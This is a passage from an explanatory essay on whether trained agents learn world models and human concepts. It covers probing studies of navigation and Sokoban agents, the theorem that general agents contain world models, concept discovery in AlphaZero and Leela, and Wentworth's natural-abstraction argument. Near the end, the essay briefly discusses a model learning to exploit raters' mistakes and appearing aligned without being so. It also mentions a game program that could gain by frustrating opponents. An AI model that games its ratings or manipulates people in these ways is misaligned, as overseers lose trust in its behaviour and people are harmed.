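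The team also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering places within 2.5 metres of its path. The area shared by the drawn and true plans averaged 32.5% of the total area covered by either, compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained network. Some of the plan came from patterns the decoder had learned from houses. For example, when the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

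### When a map is worth keeping

Two other experiments by Wijmans and colleagues suggest why the blind agents needed a map. In one, they trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates. It learned the shortest routes, did not learn to follow walls, and reached every goal in that house but none in a new one. Like the CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels, it could memorise what to do. However, the team changed both the coordinates and the number of houses, so either change could explain the difference. They also compared only the routes, so it is unclear what this agent's memory contained.

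In the other, they tried to decode floor plans from an agent with a depth camera. The decoded plans overlapped the true ones by 40.1%, slightly less than the 42.9% for an untrained network. The trained agent did better on the average of the accuracies for free and blocked areas, at 61.8% against 53.1%. These results may be mixed because an agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. But the sighted agent also had a different network and trained in different houses, so vision may not be the only cause.

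The blind agents' memory also held less information about detours than about the rest of the route. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% included at least one detour in which the agent walked in a rough loop, and these loops took 101 steps on average. A decoder that estimated the agent's earlier positions was less accurate for positions on these loops. The agent had experienced the loops just as it had the rest of the route, but remembering them would not help it reach the goal.

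### Agents that have to work out where they are

Unlike the blind agents, the agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) did not receive their exact position at every step. They moved around ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid, and saw only the 9 by 11 squares around them. They had to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and earned more reward when their health, food, water and energy were all above half. Food ran out temporarily wherever an agent ate, so the agent had to leave and return later. The layout changed every episode.

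Trained agents first explored widely and then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places with more food and fewer predators. Agents without memory did much worse. A linear decoder could use an agent's memory to estimate its position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

This result depended on an auxiliary objective that trained the network to predict its own position relative to the starting point. When the researchers removed this objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Position was therefore useful for the task, but reward alone didn't lead the network to encode it in a form that the decoder could read. The agents in GoalCycle3D had the same difficulty encoding the expert's position.

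Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the predictions of future position as a sign of planning. A simpler explanation is that where an agent will be in 50 steps depends on where it is now. An agent at the edge of the arena, for example, can't go any further outwards. A decoder could make a fair prediction from the agent's current position and habits without finding a plan in the agent's memory. Comparing the decoder with one given only the agent's true position would help to settle this.

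### Plans that experimenters can read and change

There is better evidence of planning in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board and doesn't have to remember anything, but it can't see which pushes will cause problems many moves later.

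*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent trained on 250 million moves. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the environment. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and performs three rounds of computation before each move.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if any, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if any. They took the correct answers from the agent's later moves. A probe given only the 32 numbers for a square did far better than one given the contents of the same square on the board. That baseline is easy to beat, because a single square contains no information about the rest of the board.

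When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate while the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting.

The researchers then tried to change the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one of the boxes to a target by a short or a long route. In both kinds of level, it normally chose the short one. For each possible answer, the probe has a list of weights, w. Adding w to a square's activity h pushes the activity towards that answer:

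h′ = h + w

They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added random weights of similar size. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
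|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random weights varied a lot between repetitions, but the probe weights did better in every comparison. The agent was therefore using what the probes had found. During training, it also began to benefit reliably from extra waiting time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

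The design of the network may have made planning easier to learn, because its activity has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in another type of network and in another game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment. A plan covers only the actions the agent is going to take, while a full world model would also predict the results of actions the agent rejects.

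### What "general" and "world model" mean in the theorem

In these experiments, some agents learned maps or plans and others apparently didn't. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask when an agent can't avoid learning about its world.

The answer depends on what counts as a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that people use the term for anything from a video generator to a policy that captures some of the world implicitly. Richens and colleagues use it for a model that estimates, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s′|s, a) that the next state will be s′, to within a stated error. By this definition, a floor plan alone is not a world model, because it describes the state of the house rather than how actions change it.

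The theorem concerns a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses an action based on the situation and the goal it is given. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence, as in "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher, then return to the charger". A compound goal is achieved by completing any one of several alternative sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence, so the example has a depth of 3.

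The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to satisfy a regret bound:

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible P(success)

Here δ is the failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent has to achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and the agent must always choose the same action in the same circumstances.

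### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot can press a worn button that opens a door with probability p. We want to find p by watching what the robot chooses to do. We give it a compound goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left first, then press the button ten times, with the door opening at most k times.
- Turn right first, then press the button ten times, with the door opening more than k times.

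The robot can always get back to the button, and nothing else it does affects whether the door opens. Its only real decision is therefore which way to turn first. If p is 0.3, these are the chances of success:

| k | Turn left: at most k openings | Turn right: more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The best choice changes from right to left when k reaches 3. We can find this point without knowing p by giving the robot the goal for each k and noting which way it turns first. If the change comes at 3 out of 10 presses, p is about 0.3, though any value between about 0.26 and 0.36 would produce a change at the same place. More presses narrow this range.

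An imperfect robot may switch between turning left and right at the wrong value of k, but the regret bound δ limits how far off it can be. When k is 2, turning right succeeds with probability 0.62. If δ is 0.1, the robot has to succeed with probability at least 0.56, so it can't turn left. If δ is 0.4, it only needs 0.37, so turning left is good enough.

Each press adds two steps to the goal, one for pressing the button and one for the result, and the first turn adds one more. Ten presses therefore make a goal of depth 21. For a maximum goal depth of n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated probability P̂ satisfies

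|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it reaches that rate on very deep goals, its choices still reveal the probability to within 0.05. The same method works for every state, action and outcome, so the policy determines a model of the entire world. For each probability, the agent needs to be competent only at a small set of goals like those above, not at every goal of that depth.

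The bound is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 201, the error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times P. An agent could satisfy the regret bound at this depth while treating such an event as impossible. If a person objects to something one time in a thousand, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned that the person ever objects.

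Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience. With goals of depth 200, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the regret bound, but the method still worked on average. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test whether a model-free agent would form one.

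### Why a short-sighted agent escapes

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only goals about the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If one button opens a door with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.2, the agent should press the first, and it should do the same if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8.

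The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effect. Any choice a short-sighted agent makes there is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices can't reveal those probabilities. Longer goals avoid the problem because they make the agent compare the probability of an event with a threshold that we can set. In the example, each value of k sets a different threshold.

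### Agents that cope with a changed world

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved an earlier theorem about agents that face changes in the world rather than new goals. Richens and colleagues summarise it as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of these changes must have learned a causal model of its world.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals, because it needs a causal model, which contains more than transition probabilities. Suppose a person's face turns red whenever they are angry. In an unchanging world, an agent with many goals only needs to know how likely anger and a red face are to occur together after each action, not which causes the other. But if the person gets sunburnt, an agent that knows anger causes the red face can work out that a red face is now a poor sign of anger.

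### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

A robot that chooses at random might turn left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. In that case, we look for the point where left becomes the more frequent choice. This works only if δ is below ½, because a robot that tossed a coin for every compound goal would always succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The error bound is also looser, rising from about 0.05 to about 0.07 for 100 presses with p at 0.3 and δ at 0.1.

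The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if all the states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent's choices can still reveal the world's probabilities because the goals refer to the real states and there is no time limit. A robot that can't tell where it is can wander at random until it has pressed the button often enough. Its only important decision is still the first turn, which must reflect the true value of p to be correct. The robot may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

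Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It can also fail if the goals depend on what the agent observes rather than on the real state. If every state looks the same, an agent can achieve all such goals without knowing the transition probabilities. Agents usually train on rewards that depend on the real state, as the blind agents did, but no theorem yet describes how much agents with observation-based goals must learn.

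Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. We can ask the robot to choose between the door opening once and the door staying shut several times in a row. If p is 0.3, the door stays shut three times in a row with probability 0.34 and four times with probability 0.24. A perfect robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. From these two choices alone, we can infer that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

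### What the theorems don't guarantee

These theorems do not apply to the blind agents' maps. A goal such as "go to this point" has a depth of only 1, and the maps describe houses the agents first encountered during the test, whereas the theorems concern a fixed world that the policy already reflects.

The proofs also don't guarantee that a probe would find the model. The method recovers the model from the policy's choices across many goals. In principle, an agent could store the right first action for every goal in a huge table, which would determine p without containing it as an entry. Similarly, a network might make the right choices without any pattern of activity that represents p. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

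Conversely, an agent may represent its world well but plan badly, in which case a probe could find knowledge that the agent's choices don't reveal.

Richens and colleagues hope that people will use such methods to extract models from capable agents and check whether the agents' plans are safe. But the methods require many questions even in the paper's small test world, which has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 repetitions per goal, an efficient search needs about seven questions for each combination, or 14,000 in total. A realistic world has far too many states for this, and the researchers leave more practical methods to future work.

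For human-relevant concepts, the most important limit is that an agent needs to model only what affects its goals. Suppose the state of the apple world includes the person's mood, and an agent is good at goals such as "collect ten apples and make the person angry at most twice". Its choices must reveal how likely each action is to make the person angry. If its goals involve only apples, it needs to know about the person only as far as they affect the apples. It could learn that apples tend to disappear after it has taken five, without learning whether the cause is an angry person or a hole in the basket.

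The model doesn't include a preference that never affects what happens. If a person would prefer the agent to leave the apples alone but never reacts, no transition probability depends on that preference. Knowing how a person reacts also doesn't make an agent considerate, because an agent that satisfied the regret bound for all goals would have to be as good at making the person angry as at keeping them calm.

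### How little a single task requires

An agent with only one task can ignore much more of its environment. If moving right always earns the most reward, a policy of always moving right is optimal and reveals almost nothing about the world.

Richens and colleagues use this possibility to criticise the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). The theorem was meant to show that anything able to control a system is in some sense a model of it, but it proves only that, under strong assumptions, the controller must always respond to the same state in the same way. A controller that takes the same action in every state meets this condition without modelling anything.

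We can also calculate how much a policy for one task could reveal at most. If the agent sees the full state, an optimal policy for a single reward needs only one action per state. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ such policies, so knowing which one is optimal gives at most

20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits

In the test world of Richens and colleagues, each of the 100 combinations of state and action has five possible outcomes. The five probabilities must add up to 1, so there are four to determine for each combination and 400 in total. A policy for one task therefore provides at most about 0.12 bits per probability. The theorem for general agents avoids this limit because a policy that handles many goals provides new information with each goal.

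An agent may contain more information than its policy reveals. The Q-values of a DQN, like the one in the apple world, are an example. If they are exact, they satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum is over the possible next states s′. Even if we know the rewards and which outcomes are possible, this gives only one equation for the four unknown probabilities of each state and action. Many different worlds would fit the same Q-values. Exact values for four sufficiently different rewards would be enough to determine the probabilities.

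These calculations cover only what an agent needs, and training doesn't always remove the rest. The networks that encoded the tense of a verb, for example, had no use for it. A probe may therefore find facts about people in an agent with a narrow task, but the task doesn't guarantee that they will be there. An agent that only collects apples and avoids losing them needs to know just one thing about the person at each moment, whether they are a reason to switch on the fence. To ensure that the agent learns how the person responds to anything else, its designers would have to give it goals whose success depends on those responses.

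## Chess: human concepts learned without human games

The theorems about world models guarantee little about an agent with a single goal, such as winning at chess. But one neural network trained for that goal learned to encode many of the concepts that human players use, even though its training included no human games.

The network is part of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Like the CoinRun agent's network, it outputs a policy and a value, which here estimates how the game will end. A search uses both to explore possible continuations. The network started with random weights. Training moved its policy towards the moves the search favoured, and its value towards the results of the games.

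Networks trained on people's photographs or writing may get human concepts from that data. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that AlphaZero is a good test case because it learned chess without human games, which rules out that source.

### Turning chess concepts into labels

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a function that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones score material (the strength of each side's remaining pieces), king safety, threats, and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers took these from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers wrote the scoring rules by hand. They also added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a pawn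 is pinned to the king.

They then trained linear probes to predict each concept from the network's activity, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. For concepts with a range of values, they measured success by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value for a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, then r² is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

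The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the network's 20 layers at many points during a million training steps. All the probes used positions from the same database of human games, so a change in score during training had to come from a change in the network.

The study included comparisons that the apple experiment partly lacked: probes on the raw board, probes on the untrained network, and probes trained to predict random numbers. The random-number probes scored zero everywhere. A second AlphaZero, trained from different random weights, developed the concepts in much the same way.

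### What appeared and when

Many concepts were hard to decode from the network until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became easier. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that after 64,000 steps, probes could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Other probes could detect whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, or whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move. The network therefore encoded some information about what the opponent might do next.

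The researchers predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from six of Stockfish's scores to find out when each concept began to matter to it. Material became a useful predictor at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. In a separate calculation that used only the number of each kind of piece, the weights approached the piece values given in chess books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version trained for 32,000 steps beat the one trained for 16,000 because it had a better grasp of material, and that the next improvement came mainly from understanding king safety.

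Some concepts scored low throughout, and a disproportionate number of these concerned pawns. One example is the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The network may not encode these concepts, or the probes may fail to detect them, since there are more pawns on the board than pieces of any other type and a probe with few non-zero weights may not cover them all. The score for threats peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell sharply. Later layers may discard this information after using it, or hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

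In all 12 extreme cases where the probe predicted a higher overall score for White than Stockfish gave, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish extends its search during exchanges, so its score for a single position can leave out their results. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the remaining captures. What a network needs to encode therefore depends partly on what the rest of the program does.

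McGrath and colleagues caution that no probe score proves a concept is represented, and that a probe may be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept. Testing a concept by changing the board is difficult because the change may affect other concepts too. Removing a threat to the queen, for example, may also create a check. Changing the network's activity instead could put the network into states that never occur in play. The study therefore shows that AlphaZero's activity correlates with human concepts, but not that AlphaZero uses them to choose its moves.

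### Finding only what one looks for

The probes tested only concepts from a list that people had written. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide concepts missing from the list and bias the picture towards human ones. The study also mostly tested concepts that are useful for winning, because the list drew on scores that Stockfish's developers wrote to help a program win. It did not test whether AlphaZero encodes what makes a game exciting to watch.

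The researchers also looked for patterns without labels, by compressing the activity of each layer into 36 recurring components. Some were easy to interpret, including one that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but most components in the later layers remained unexplained.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in another network, which plays at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. Human concepts may describe such a network's early computation better than the later computation that decides the move.

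A different approach is to search for concepts that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, began with positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another. For each, they looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

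at every step t, where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity along the better line and z⁻ₜ its activity along the worse one. Suppose the activity is (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the better line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the worse one. The weights (1, 0) meet the condition, because the first number is always higher along the better line. The weights (0, 1) don't.

The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that examples of it helped another network, which did not know the concept, play similar positions. The second kept a concept only if it was novel, meaning that it contained information present in AlphaZero's network activity on its own games but not on human games. According to the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the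 rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100.

Four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in other puzzles, and then solved new ones. In one example, where most players would continue attacking the enemy king, AlphaZero withdrew its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which was the only way to keep its advantage.

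After the teaching, the grandmasters' scores rose by 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points. These gains are encouraging but uncertain, because each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. If the puzzles were split evenly across the three stages, each was worth between 6 and 8 points, so the smallest gain was one more puzzle solved. A comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves would show how much of the improvement came from practice. Schut and colleagues also report that the teaching did not work for every concept.

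The novelty filter measures what the network encodes when it processes human games, which is not quite the same as what people know, since a grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in play. The teachability filter removed nearly all the concepts before the grandmasters could see them, so their success shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts but is little evidence about the rest.

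### Future moves inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero, an engine that also learns from self-play, provides better evidence that a chess network uses what it encodes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined whether Leela's policy network, run without search, considers later moves when it chooses its first. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

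The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move. They then copied the activity at one square from the changed board into the network as it processed the original. Copying the activity at the square where the third move would end reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in the layer with the clearest effect, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle that was not involved in the change or in these two moves reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

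They also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. It is one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary ones. They also followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network also processes information about the fifth and seventh moves, though the evidence for the seventh is weak. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another. The effects varied greatly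 with the type of position.

Leela's network can find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the middle layers favoured the correct move but the final output was a different, usually quieter one. The tests that had revealed look-ahead in solved puzzles gave similar results in 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles.

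The later layers increasingly favoured moves that kept the king safe and reduced the opponent's threats, as measured by Stockfish's scores. To test whether this caused the mistakes, the researchers found the change in activity that makes the network put more weight on reducing threats, then applied the opposite change. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed some it had solved before. Changing the activity in random directions helped much less.

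The AlphaZero study included no intervention of this kind. The result suggests that safety usefully describes what drives the network's choices. It doesn't show that the network contains Stockfish's formula for threats, because the researchers derived the change from the network's choice of moves rather than from a probe for the concept.

The mistakes also suggest that common situations can shape a network's behavior more than rare ones. The correct move in a forgotten puzzle often begins a sacrifice, which conflicts with the cautious play that suits most positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training targets, and the search gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. Training would therefore have corrected the mistakes if such positions had come up often enough.

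### Why a shared game can produce shared concepts

People and AlphaZero play chess by the same rules and with the same aim. Losing a queen for nothing or exposing the king makes it harder for either of them to win, so any learner that predicts who will win needs to take material and king safety into account. This is enough to explain why some of AlphaZero's concepts resemble ours, even though it learned nothing from people.

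McGrath and colleagues found that human players' first moves became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero's became less varied during training. In recorded human games from before 1800, the first move had an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century, this had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely, an entropy of 4.32 bits, and narrowed them down to about 3.

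There is less reason to expect networks to agree where the game doesn't favour one choice. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two standard replies of about equal merit. Two of four AlphaZero networks settled on one and two on the other. Learners that share rules and an aim can therefore arrive at the same concepts where those concepts affect the result, and still differ in other ways.

The same reasoning gives no reason to expect AlphaZero to represent concepts that matter to people but don't help it win. Its network has to anticipate the opponent's moves, but the opponent always plays to win, so the network doesn't need to infer the opponent's goal. The opponent's enjoyment of the game doesn't appear on the board or change which move is best. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program, and nothing in its training corresponds to a bored or frustrated person.

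Training on human games can lead a network to encode facts about the players. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in written records of real games. The model learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps to predict their moves. Adding a vector that represents skill to the model's activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

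An opponent's mood could also become relevant if it affected the result. Suppose a solid move wins 50% of the time, while a trap always wins if the opponent makes a mistake and wins 30% of the time otherwise. If calm opponents make the mistake 10% of the time and frustrated opponents make it 40% of the time, the trap wins 37% of games against calm opponents and 58% against frustrated ones. A program that could detect frustration would then win more often by setting the trap only against frustrated opponents. But training would reward it for representing frustration only as a source of mistakes, and the program might win even more often by causing frustration.

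## Language models: trained on human text, then on reward

Karvonen's chess model learned to estimate the players' skill because skill helps to predict their moves. A language model trains in a similar way on much broader data. Its first environment is an enormous amount of text written by people, where it learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards whole answers.

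In the first environment, the penalty for each token is −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a story reads "Mara shook the empty milk carton, put on her coat and walked to the", and the next word is "shop". A model that knows only which words tend to follow "walked to the" might give "shop" a probability of 0.1, for a penalty of 3.3 bits. A model that also encodes what Mara wants might give it 0.6, for a penalty of 0.7 bits.

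In the apple world, a person's mood mattered to the agent only when it was about to lose apples. Text is a much richer source of information about people, because it is full of people who want different things, and their wishes affect which words are likely to come next.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a learner like this may come to represent human values without anyone intending it. He first points out that a simulation of every molecule in a person would predict everything the person does, so in one sense it would contain the person's values, but we couldn't tell which part of the simulation the values are. The same is true of the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks often have a single neuron, channel or direction that responds to trees.

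Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about something that still matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules have no predictable effect far away, because noise hides their influence. A learner with limited capacity can't keep track of every molecule, so it does best to keep the summary. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learners will arrive at the same summaries for this reason.

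Wentworth later restated the idea in terms of redundancy, which Barlow also came to see as a source of knowledge. In this version, a natural abstraction is information present in many separate places, so a learner can recover it from any of several. For example, a learner can identify a tree's species from almost any of its leaves, but can find the position of a single molecule only by observing that molecule.

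A small calculation shows why a predictor benefits from such information. Suppose a character in a novel either wants to leave town or doesn't, with equal probability. Each hint in the text can point either way, and it points the right way 80% of the time. Compare a predictor that infers the wish from the hints with one that treats the hints as unrelated. Over n hints, the first predictor saves

saving = n × (1 − 0.72) − I

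Here 0.72 bits is the uncertainty that remains about each hint once the wish is known. I is the information that the hints give about the wish, which is at most 1 bit. We subtract it because the predictor has to work out the wish. With one hint, I is 0.28 bits and the saving is zero. The saving is about 0.1 bits with two hints and about 27 bits with 100. So modelling a hidden fact helps a predictor only if the fact shows up more than once, and it helps more the more often the fact shows up.

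In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world. Experiments therefore have to test separately whether a trained network's internals reflect that structure.

### Wentworth's 10%

Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction much as "tree" is, and that values are part of the information it contains, as a branching pattern is part of the information in "tree". He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a "simple embedding of human values", meaning that some fairly simple pattern of activity would encode them. He adds that we might not recognise the pattern, because it isn't clear what kind of thing to look for.

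A model that represents human values does not necessarily pursue them, so Wentworth needs a second step, in which developers train the model further on data about what people want. This data is only a proxy, so a model trained on ratings, for example, could learn to predict the ratings exactly, including raters' usual mistakes. But if the model already has a simple representation of human values, training might more easily lead it to use that representation, and it might never learn how raters produce their ratings.

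The second step requires data good enough to make human values a useful guide, but noisy enough that the model can't learn the rating process itself. Wentworth admits that there may be no data that meets both conditions. He gives the first step a 70% chance, and the second a 10–20% chance if the first succeeds, so the chance that both succeed is 7–14%. His overall estimate is about 10% in the short term and maybe half that in the long term. He mainly expects training to fail by producing a system that only looks as if it is doing what people want.

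These numbers are one person's guesses. The more useful part of the argument is the condition on the second step, that the model must not get too good at modelling whatever scores it.

### Is there a better description of people?

One reply is that predictors with limited capacity do use abstractions, but better predictors may not keep using the concept of human values. A weak predictor can manage with word co-occurrence statistics, while a better one benefits from representing what people want. An even better one might predict more accurately using a finer description that includes people's habits, their tiredness, the quirks of each writer's style and perhaps eventually the workings of their brains. Values would then be a useful concept only within a narrow range of detail, and further training could lead a model to use a finer description instead.

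Suppose that knowing what someone wants lets a model predict their yes-or-no choices with 80% accuracy, and a more detailed description of the person raises this to 90%. The remaining uncertainty falls from 0.72 to 0.47 bits per choice, so training favours the more detailed description if the model has room for it. We could still work out the person's wishes from this description in principle, but the network might not encode them in any single direction, which is the difficulty Wentworth started from.

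Wentworth answers that no real system will have anything like the capacity for a physical simulation in the foreseeable future. That is convincing for simulating molecules, but less so for the levels of description between molecules and human concepts. In the chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied, human concepts were already harder to read from deeper layers than from early ones.

Language models may be a special case, because the text they predict describes people in coarse terms, such as "she was angry" or "he wanted the job". A model has to predict those words however well it understands the processes that underlie them. Training therefore continues to favor representing concepts that people have words for, and does less to favor representing values that people act on but seldom mention.

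### Bursty and rare items

A model trained only to predict text can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) attributed this ability, which was still unexplained at the time, partly to the statistics of the training data.

Researchers trained transformers, the networks used in language models, on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labeled characters, then one more for the network to label. In a "bursty" sequence, the last character had already appeared several times with its label. Words can be bursty too. For example, a surname may occur ten times in one article and never in the next thousand. The network could either look up the label in the sequence or store each character's label in its weights.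 To find out which it had learned, the researchers tested it on new characters, whose labels it could only get from the sequence.

Networks learned to use the context when many of the training sequences were bursty and when there were many kinds of character. With few kinds, they tended to memorise the labels, much as CoinRun agents memorised 100 levels. The two abilities usually competed, but a skewed distribution allowed a network to have both:

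frequency of the item ranked r ∝ 1/r^α

If α is 1, the most common item occurs twice as often as the second and 100 times as often as the hundredth. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern. With α near 1, the networks memorised the common characters and still used the context for rare ones. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not learn to use the context, so the architecture mattered as well.

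Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) then trained such networks for longer and found that the ability to learn from context could fade as the networks came to rely on their weights instead. DeepMind's agent similarly stopped relying on the expert once it could solve the task alone. Today's language models routinely learn from context, so these experiments are now mainly useful for explaining how that ability arises.

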